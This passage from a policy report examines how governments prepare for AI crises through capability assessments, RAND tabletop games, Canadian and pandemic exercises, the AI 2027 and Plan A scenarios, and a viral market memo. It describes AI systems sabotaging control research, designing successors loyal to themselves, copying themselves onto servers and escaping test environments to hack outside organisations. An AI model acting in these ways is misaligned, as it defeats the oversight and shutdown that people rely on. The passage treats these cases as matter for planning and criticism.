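In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Getting the government's own institutions to act and organising joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start on such capabilities before agreeing how much risk it will accept.

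The rules agree partly because four of the five require only partial effectiveness. The decisive-only rule sets a higher standard and gives a different ranking. Under it, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems counted in 32 per cent, the highest share. A government that prepared only the capabilities at the top of the other rankings could organise its response well and still have no means of stopping the AI.

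The findings about preparation time may be more useful. The raters thought governments would generally need to prepare in advance for all but one of the 13 capabilities. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats, where existing institutions could do more.

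Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may effectively have no capability to respond. That seems too strong, because the raters could mark a capability only as necessary or not, so they could not record a response that failed to stop a crisis but halved the damage.

Team members did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they treat the results as tentative. A full assessment would cover 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario. With five judgements for each pair, one rater would make up to 9,100 judgements. The team tried using language models as raters, but says that researchers must first check the models' ratings against those of experts.

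Even with perfect ratings, the choice of scenarios would influence the list of capabilities. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed its list. The method also leaves out what each capability would cost and when to invest in it, so a ministry would still need a budget and triggers for investing.

Britain could do this work within its existing National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies, although no body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with two inexpensive measures: naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist. An official could do both without waiting for the other 52 ratings.

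### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

A list of capabilities can look complete until people try to use it under pressure. Several organisations, including the AI Futures Project, therefore run tabletop exercises on AI. RAND's "Day After AGI" games use a format it had earlier applied to nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 exercise in which senior people from government and industry worked through a hypothetical future conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way.

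An AGI game usually has 10 to 16 players and lasts two hours. In many games, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an immediate crisis and a sign of a larger change under way. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The players work out what the event means, then recommend an immediate response and longer-term measures.

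RAND's Rich Girven describes the games as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative. The centre that runs them has held hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

The early reports each covered one scenario. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, for instance, drew on four runs. Four reports from 2026 cover larger groups of games:

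| Subject | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
| Economic and societal effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Any game held in Europe or set there |
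| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |

The games in these reports add up to 76, but some probably appear in more than one report. Business and Civil Society is in both groups of 26, and European Energy fits both the loss-of-control report and the European one. If the overlap is as large as the descriptions allow, there were only 37 separate games. The same concern in two reports may therefore come from the same players.

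### Cyber Surprise from first move to lessons

The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of one RAND scenario from 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials.

The story starts when American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and repair weaknesses in software. As the system comes into use, American spies lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit US manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan also suffers severe disruption while an approaching typhoon threatens its chip factories. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, the AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion.

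Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using their remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They also complained that they knew too little about the Chinese system and how far comparable American models had progressed. They wanted governments to have playbooks ready for protecting infrastructure, handling economic disruption and working with allies.

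Some of these findings partly reflect the game's design. The scenario writers made American access shrink by the day, which gave players a reason to hurry, and left the source of the attacks uncertain. Players might have been more patient if access had been stable. The request for playbooks is more useful to planners, because players could draw on their knowledge of real institutions and officials could check whether such playbooks exist.

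### What the game reports measure

RAND states that the games help prepare policymakers. Its reports summarize the problems players noticed and the measures they thought necessary, but do not record whether a government later adopted any of those measures.

For RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, note-takers used a standard template, and researchers then used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and checked the result. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. The warning is useful as a record of what players worried about, but the 26 groups did not reach it independently, since RAND had given them scenarios about AI-driven economic disruption. The recommendation that followed was to authorise emergency spending powers in advance and have them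 take effect when job losses pass a threshold, which is specific enough to check later.

The players' positions also affect what preparation can follow an exercise. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. Players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They found serious gaps in coordination between federal and state authorities, but few of them were in a position to close them.

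Exercises with serving officials can lead more directly to action. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In *Red Kraken*, run by the Washington think tank CSIS, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the American side against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine. A member of Congress who finds that a legal power is missing can introduce a bill, so these exercises are good candidates for a follow-up.

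### Canada's workshop and the developers' own exercises

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance and joined a discussion, but the officials were not given a crisis to manage.

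Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers combined three uncertainties: how fast capabilities grow, how well people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier. They chose five scenarios for 2030 that would bring out neglected risks, and matched each with a possible response:

| Scenario | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
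| AI Stall | Misuse of AI | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI with weak points across society | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: several controllable superintelligences | Very fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
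| Rogue superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

This is closer to a plan than most scenario sets. However, the table pairs each response only with the future it suits, while a stress test would try each response in all five futures. Promoting adoption makes sense if AI stalls, but it could worsen Precarious Precipice, where part of the danger is that people hand too many decisions to AI. The recommendations partly deal with this by proposing limits on AI in areas such as nuclear missile launch. Cass-Beggs and da Mota address their main recommendations to governments in general, without naming a department or a deadline, so it would be hard to tell later whether Ottawa had followed them.

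AI developers are preparing too, but partly for a different problem, the public backlash that could follow a catastrophe. In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the scenarios include a swarm of AI agents escaping a company's test environment and criminals misusing available models. Either could cause a cyberattack that disrupts banking, internet access, electricity or water.

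Much of the planning concerns the political reaction. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes companies preparing to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules. OpenAI told Axios that teams work through a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. All of this coverage is based on a single Axios report.

A company that can brief Congress within a day may not be able to shut down the agents, warn the affected banks and preserve the evidence. The public has more reason to care about those tasks than about the briefing. Governments could ask developers to rehearse them with the regulators and infrastructure operators who would depend on them.

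### What followed the pandemic exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Nobody can yet compare the participants' recommendations with a real event, but that comparison is possible for the large pandemic exercises that health officials in Britain and the United States held shortly before Covid-19.

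In October 2016, Public Health England, then the government's health-protection agency, ran a three-day exercise called Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, health officials, local emergency planners and prison staff. The exercise began in the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that sickened up to half the population and would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The agency concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic and identified 22 detailed lessons.

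Officials acted on some of them. They drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic. That draft became the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Without the draft, civil servants would have had to work out the powers while the virus was spreading.

Other lessons had much less effect. Local planners in Cygnus had doubted that social care could cope if hospitals moved patients out to free beds. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged patients, many of them untested for the virus, to care homes. By June 2020, officials counted only eight of the 22 lessons as complete. From late 2018, the government had moved staff from pandemic work to preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. It also kept the Cygnus report unpublished until October 2020, so few outsiders could press the government to finish the work.

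The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Influenza had topped the national risk register since 2008, and the government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was about influenza. The strategy focused on coping with the disease once it had spread and paid little attention to stopping the spread. Britain therefore entered 2020 without a system for large-scale testing and tracing or a worked-out plan for lockdowns.

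Preparing for influenza was reasonable, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but treating other diseases as much smaller problems was a mistake. The 2017 risk register estimated up to 750,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic, but only up to 100 from a new infectious disease. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials who read the register's estimates had little reason to spend money preparing for a new infectious disease.

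The government had even rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, health officials practised responding to Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). They found that they needed to compare quarantine with self-isolation and to have a way to collect data on patients' contacts. Rehearsing a scenario closer to the COVID-19 pandemic did not help much, because the government did too little to follow up.

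Mengesha and colleagues write that planning for influenza made the response to Covid-19 ineffective because the plans had not allowed for people spreading the virus without symptoms. That goes too far, since the draft legislation was useful for both diseases, though the stockpiled influenza drugs were not. A list of capabilities might have helped planners see which preparations would carry over to other diseases, but only if their scenarios had included a disease worth containing. If they had considered only influenza, they could have rated mass contact tracing as pointless.

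The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came much closer to the pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran it from January to August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought back a new influenza virus that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, and found that the country could not quickly make enough masks and other medical supplies. States also differed over closing schools.

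A draft report was ready in October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. Nobody could have built mask factories in that time, but officials could have decided who was in charge. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that the White House defended its record by pointing to an order to improve influenza vaccines and a move to increase funding for work on pandemic threats. The vaccine order was a response to the exercise, but it would have helped only in an influenza pandemic.

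### What a follow-up of AI exercises would record

The inquiry recommended that British governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. Organisers of AI exercises could adopt the same deadlines and keep a record of each lesson. Suppose players in a loss-of-control game could not say who had the power to make a cloud company shut down an AI model. The entry might look like this:

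| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Gap found | Nobody could name an official with the power to order a shutdown |
| Situation before the game | No department had the power |
| Person responsible and deadline | The interior ministry's chief lawyer, six months |
| Decision | Draft order approved, or rejected with reasons |
| Evidence | The signed order, and the time staff needed in an unannounced drill |
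| Other possible causes | A bill on AI incidents was already before parliament |
| Range of use | Scenarios in which the power would help, and those in which it would not |

The row on other causes is there to stop organisers taking credit for work that would have happened anyway. For example, California's SB-53 has required large AI developers to report incidents since January 2026, so a new state office to receive those reports would be weak evidence that a game had worked. Comparing departments that took part with similar ones that did not would give better evidence. The last row would show when a government is preparing for one AI crisis as narrowly as Britain prepared for influenza.

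A simple count of completed lessons can mislead, because updating a telephone list would count as much as passing a law. The record should therefore mark which gaps would stop the whole response. It should also allow for staff turnover, so that if the lawyer who drafted an order leaves, her successor can find and use it. Governments may have to keep some entries secret, but a parliamentary committee could still check them.

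Organisers can use incidents short of a catastrophe to test the results of their exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions recent incidents in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. After an incident like that, organisers could ask officials when they learned of it, whom they called and what they had the power to do, then compare the answers of those who had played a loss-of-control game with the answers of those who had not.

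## One detailed story: AI 2027 and its successors

Government scenario sets usually contain about five short narratives, and their writers decline to say which is most likely. The best-known alternative for AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a single long story written as a prediction. It appeared online in April 2025 and describes the coming years over about 50 pages, period by period and eventually month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the story. Co-author Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

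### The story and its two endings

The story is about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster with the agents than they would with human staff alone, and by September 2027 they improve about 50 times faster. That month, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research on keeping AI under control. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this in October. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

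The story splits at that decision. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. Officials come to trust the successor, give it a growing role in the military and the economy, and lose control of it. In the slowdown ending, people remain in charge of AI. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the sequel, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

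The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible. They based the slowdown ending on the most likely way they could find for people to stay in control from the same starting point. More than 100 people gave feedback. The project took five people more than half a year of full-time work, Kokotajlo estimated in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview by the writer Jasmine Sun.

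*AI 2027* states that it aims for predictive accuracy and that neither of its endings is a recommendation. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a later post by the AI Futures Project, calls the story a "descriptive forecast".

### The forecasts behind the dates

Separate research papers support the story, including forecasts of when AI will automate coding and how fast it will improve after that. The race ending uses these dates:

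| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

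For each step, the authors estimated how long it would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortened that time to account for help from AI. A step that would take humans 20 years would take about ten months if AI made the work 25 times faster, but four years if AI made it only 5 times faster. The date therefore depends heavily on a speed-up that nobody has observed on that scale.

AI 2027 also attributes only about half of AI progress to better algorithms. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so when algorithmic research goes ten times faster in the story, overall progress goes only about five times faster.

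AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its forecast for 2025 and 2026, which mostly extends existing trends, than in its forecast for later years. During 2027, the story has AI go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 describes that pace as roughly a median guess, but says it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. A change that takes one year in the story could therefore take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, a range that an official who remembers only "December 2027" would miss.

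### Readers in government

Rodriguez and Cox report that the story had millions of readers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance was one of them. In public remarks, Vance questioned whether China would join a pause on AI, but he did not dismiss the idea. Congressional staffers were among those who commented on a draft of the story.

This is evidence that officials read the story, but not that they used it to plan. Axios mentions no order, budget or emergency plan that Vance or his office based on it. Some readers may have prepared in private, and a vice president who takes the risk seriously may act on it later. But it is unproven that *AI 2027* has led any government organisation to have something new or do something differently.

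Part of the reason may be that nobody in government had the job of applying *AI 2027*. The Government Office for Science presents its 2026 set of scenarios as a shared baseline for departments and has a team to help them use it. Readers of *AI 2027* have to work out for themselves which parts concern their office.

### Testing a policy by writing it into a story

The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who proposes a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better, an exercise it calls "scenario scrutiny". The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each actor has already done everything that serves its interests. If no one can write a plausible story, the plan probably has a serious flaw.

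Some proposals are empty. Almost everyone can support "democratic, multinational development" of AGI, but someone who has to describe it may not know which countries would take part or what those countries would decide together. Other proposals have a goal but no plan for what to do after reaching it. Suppose the United States beats China to AGI by a year. It could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China a licence or simply enjoying the economic growth, and a government that hasn't chosen between these options doesn't have a strategy.

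A story can also expose a bad analogy. Governments have often responded to automation by retraining workers, because earlier machines created new kinds of jobs. If AI can do all office work, displaced staff might train for manual jobs, but the story must then cover how soon AI researchers build robots that do those jobs too. Similarly, someone who writes about a treaty to slow AI development has to explain why each country would keep to it when cheating could put it ahead.

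The AI Futures Project found an inconsistency in its own plan while drafting its next scenario. The writers wanted the United States and China in the scenario to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would require each side to check that the other was complying, and much of the technology for this did not exist. The writers therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". They also changed their real-world policy priorities.

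The AI Futures Project treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement for a plan. It compares this to asking a construction firm to submit drawings and structural calculations with its bid, which helps weed out unrealistic bids but doesn't mean the firm should win the contract. A plan can work in the story its supporters wrote and fail in every other, so officials would still need to stress-test it across a set of scenarios.

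One reader of the post objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a story in which every country follows its interests could be badly wrong. The post partly allows for this, since a character may act against their interests if the story states the reason. But knowing when a leader would do so takes political judgement, which the method cannot supply.

### The costs its supporters admit

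The AI Futures Project lists four costs of scenario scrutiny:

- Readers may argue about minor details, because a story doesn't show which details matter or how sure the writer is of each. The group uses footnotes and supplements to reduce this problem.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, so busy policymakers also need a short summary.
- Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about parts they skipped over. Outside reviewers can help to find these.
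- Writers and readers may anchor on one story even though the best guess about the future may still be unlikely. The group recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and wants to write more scenarios.

The group acknowledges that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, as the experiments on vivid detail also suggest, but it claims that writing a scenario removes more confusion than abstract argument does. This is plausible when the confusion is a missing step, such as verification, because the writer notices that the next event can't happen without it. It is less plausible when the confusion is a mistaken belief about how AI works, because the writer can build the whole story on that belief without noticing a problem.

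### The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises

A writer who controls every character can make them all cooperate with the plan. The AI Futures Project guards against this with tabletop exercises, in which each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role. About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*. When the authors reached the events of 2027, they paused to run several exercises and look for ideas in what the players did. They considered turning one exercise directly into the scenario but decided to write their own.

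In one game, players asked their advanced AI systems to build reliable lie detectors for humans, an idea the authors had not considered before. American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made an agreement easier to trust. The American president in the game also used the detectors to test his staff for loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

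Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and have people playing opponents try to defeat their AI plans, as armed forces do. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he gave the example of a war game the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. By Kokotajlo's account, the planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans would not know they were coming, but the Americans did know. The British government similarly neglected most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

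### Three objections and the replies

According to Sun, the blogger titotal argued that errors in the model behind *AI 2027* gave the scenario a dangerous illusion of certainty. A story told month by month needs a date for every event, so a date based on a guessed speed-up looks as reliable as one based on a long trend. If the model is wrong, the exact dates do extra harm because readers take them as a sign of careful calculation.

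When Sun asked Kokotajlo about the illusion of certainty, he agreed that the probability of exactly this scenario was extremely small. He called it one branch of a tree of possible futures and hoped people would write others so that readers could see the alternatives. A contest for new scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, and he thought most of them were poor. His answer addresses the improbability of a long, detailed story, but not errors in the underlying model. If the model makes every date too early, other scenarios based on it will have the same error.

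Two other critics whom Sun cites say that the story obscures people's power to change course and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The plot partly supports them. OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation too late, China's overtures about arms control lead nowhere, and the worried safety researchers lose the vote. A reader could conclude that nobody can do much, but the outcome depends on a committee of ten, which would have tied if one member had changed sides.

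Kokotajlo replies that people heading for a cliff need to know about it so that the driver can brake. He takes seriously the risk that AI companies will use the story to justify going faster, which would help it come true, but thinks they would find other excuses without it. The slowdown ending also gives readers an alternative, although not all of them believe it. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, praised the scenario but called the race ending its only realistic path and said the slowdown ending relied on "wildly optimistic miracles". For readers who agree, the slowdown ending may even strengthen the belief that disaster is inevitable.

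The remaining objection is that scenarios like this one mix evidence with advocacy, because their writers frame them to serve their own goals. *AI 2027* did come from people with views on policy. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and they all considered the slowdown choice better than the race. They also chose which events to describe in detail and had a skilled writer make the story gripping.

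Kokotajlo answers that most fiction is meant to entertain or prove a point, while the events in *AI 2027* were the authors' best guesses. He adds that people who publish dates allow others to hold them to account. This answer is good for the claims about coding agents, which anyone can check, but weaker for the claims about Agent-4's goals, which nobody can check until a comparable system exists. Much of the case for slowing down depends on the claims about goals. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that the group's work emphasises the race with China because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. A forecaster can do this honestly, but readers should know that the emphasis doesn't come only from the evidence.

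### How the story has fared

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. He co-wrote the story, so he is not a neutral judge. But his claim is consistent with British officials' report that by February 2026 leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time.

One kind of danger may have appeared in real systems earlier than in the story. In the January 2027 chapter, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model might be able to hack into servers and copy itself if it escaped. By August 2026, as Lawfare's interviewer Kevin Frazier pointed out, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. These incidents are not equivalent to the safety team's finding, because a system can break out of a test without being able to survive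 on its own for weeks.

The most important predictions are not due yet. Frazier cited research suggesting that AI still lacked the creativity to choose good research questions. Kokotajlo replied that this ability doesn't appear in the story until mid-2027, so its absence in 2026 is little evidence against it.

The authors have changed their forecasts several times. When Kokotajlo began writing, his median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, was 2027. It was 2028 by publication, moved to 2030 in late 2025 and was back to about 2028 in August 2026. At that point he thought AGI would probably not arrive before the end of 2027 but probably would by 2030. These changes are a reason to judge the story's order of events separately from its dates. Shell's planners misdated the oil shock by about two years, but their simulations were still useful.

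The year in AI 2027's title has caused avoidable confusion. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 75 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027.

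Few readers of a headline will make that distinction. On the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*, Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo's work as a forecast suggesting that "some kind of machine god" might be here by 2027. His description was hedged, but it gave listeners only one year. If 2027 passes without AGI, some officials may dismiss the whole story, although its authors gave later dates a better than even chance. Others may have ignored a 25 per cent chance like the one in this example, which is high enough to matter to a government that needs two years to set up a regulator.

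### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second long scenario that it labelled a recommendation. In this story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if developers continued as fast as they could. The American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent.
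2. They move the chips to data centres that both countries' inspectors can audit. Developers have to publish their research and how they train new models, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. They raise the permitted level of AI together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. Researchers use these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.
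4. They allow superintelligence only when they are confident that AI systems are aligned with human aims.

The plan also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. The authors estimate that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times more makes it about ten times faster. If the two countries spent years building data centres and then fell out, the race would resume at a much higher speed. The plan therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Asking "what happens next?" is useful here because it reveals a danger that the plan itself creates.

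By design, the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests. This exempts the most important actor from the AI Futures Project's own test. A reader learns why China might sign the agreement but not how a president would get it past a divided Congress and hostile companies. Kokotajlo has since said he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be more realistic and would make the deal easier to reach.

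He also thought the AI researcher Richard Ngo might be right that the plan reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. Ngo thinks it would be better to reject that premise, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, argues that anyone who proposes a retraining scheme or a ban on data centres should have a picture of the future at least as good as the plan's. Frazier planned to assign the plan to his law students and have them test their own proposals against the same standard.

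The authors do not expect quick success. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen. According to Frazier, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 per cent. The title could again mislead, because 2040 is the plan's target date, not a forecast. An official who takes it as a prediction would think there were 14 years to prepare, but in the story superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

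### One long story or five short ones

A long scenario can include enough detail to expose a loophole in an agreement. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them. It interprets "deploying" as releasing a model to the public, so it can use a dangerous model internally for months without telling the institute. A British official could check any real agreement for the same loophole now, whether or not AGI is near. A two-page scenario would be more likely to contain only a general statement such as "international oversight is weak", which doesn't show the official what to check.

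A long story also shows how preparations depend on one another, as with the missing verification technology. But it can make a useful policy look worthless. The AI Futures Project argues that holding developers liable for harm would do little in *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from a secret system inside a company racing against China. It concedes that liability could help if the main danger were misuse by outsiders and the courts had time to act. An official who tested liability only in *AI 2027* would probably reject it without considering the case where it could help.

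AI progress doesn't stall in either ending of *AI 2027*, so an official can't use the scenario to estimate how much a government would regret costly precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Short sets of scenarios are better for this. The Centre for Future Generations' set, for example, includes a plateau in which AI settles into narrow uses and companies compete to offer smaller, cheaper models. In that world, a government that had spent its whole AI budget on stopping superintelligence would have little left to help its firms adopt those models.

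A ministry should therefore use a short set of scenarios to choose which policies deserve further work, and write out in detail the scenario in which its preferred policy does worst. This can take hours instead of months. The AI Futures Project has run sessions in which participants write a scenario in three hours and spend another hour reading each other's. Officials could also start from *AI 2027* and rewrite it from the first event they don't believe. If two officials' versions agree until 2028 and then differ over whether AI can automate research, the officials know which evidence to look for and roughly when it should appear.

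## How scenarios mislead public debate

An official who rewrites *AI 2027* from the first event she doubts has read the story closely. Most people learn about a scenario from a headline, a chart or a colleague's summary, which often omits the assumptions. Scenarios can mislead them in four ways:

| How it misleads | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading as a forecast | People treat the outcome as likely, although the writers gave no evidence that it is | Do readers rate the outcome as likelier than similar people who haven't read it, or repeat it without its assumptions? |
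| Agenda-setting | The published scenarios determine which futures people discuss | Do futures or policies that people discussed before publication drop out of the debate afterwards? |
| Reflexivity | People's reactions make the events more or less likely | Did somebody make a decision because of the scenario, and did it change a step in the causal chain? |
| Author's interest | Writers choose assumptions or emphasis that benefit them | Would the writers gain if readers believed the story, and do their choices lean further that way than those of people with nothing to gain? |

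A scenario can influence the events it describes. This reflexivity mainly misleads people who judge the scenario afterwards. They may mistake a warning that worked for a false alarm, or think a scenario was a good forecast when it helped cause the outcome it described.

### The Citrini memo

On 22 February 2026, the investment-research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a 7,000-word essay by its founder, James van Geelen, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They wrote it as a market memo from June 2028. In the preface, which OODA Loop reproduces in an article of the same title, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and hope it will leave readers better prepared for unlikely but severe losses.

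The story assumes AI agents soon become good and cheap enough to replace much office work. Companies dismiss staff, make higher profits and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers buy less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs in the same way. The damage then spreads to lenders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Borrowers with good credit records can't pay their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts because customers have AI write the software instead. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak.

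The 38 per cent fall is measured from the peak of a boom in the story, when the index is near 8,000, so it would leave the index at about 4,960. That is about 27 per cent below 6,838, where the real index closed on the Monday after publication.

Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) presented the scenario as a forecast with the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Lichtenberg also wrote that Citrini "predicts" a disaster in private lending. In both cases, journalists clearly dropped the scenario label, but these examples don't show how many readers took the story for a forecast.

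### What moved the market

On Monday 23 February, the Dow Jones index fell 822 points, or 1.7 per cent, and the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent. McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, put the loss at about $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour. She noted that Mastercard, DoorDash and Blackstone, which the memo mentions, fell much more than the Dow. CNBC reported that traders named the memo as one factor, according to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no "Liberation Day" from tariffs or AI risk*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first AI-related dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

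There was plenty of other news. The Associated Press report of the day, by Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, doesn't mention the memo. It gives these causes among others:

- **Tariffs.** The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday. He announced a new 10 per cent tariff the same day and raised it to 15 per cent on Saturday.
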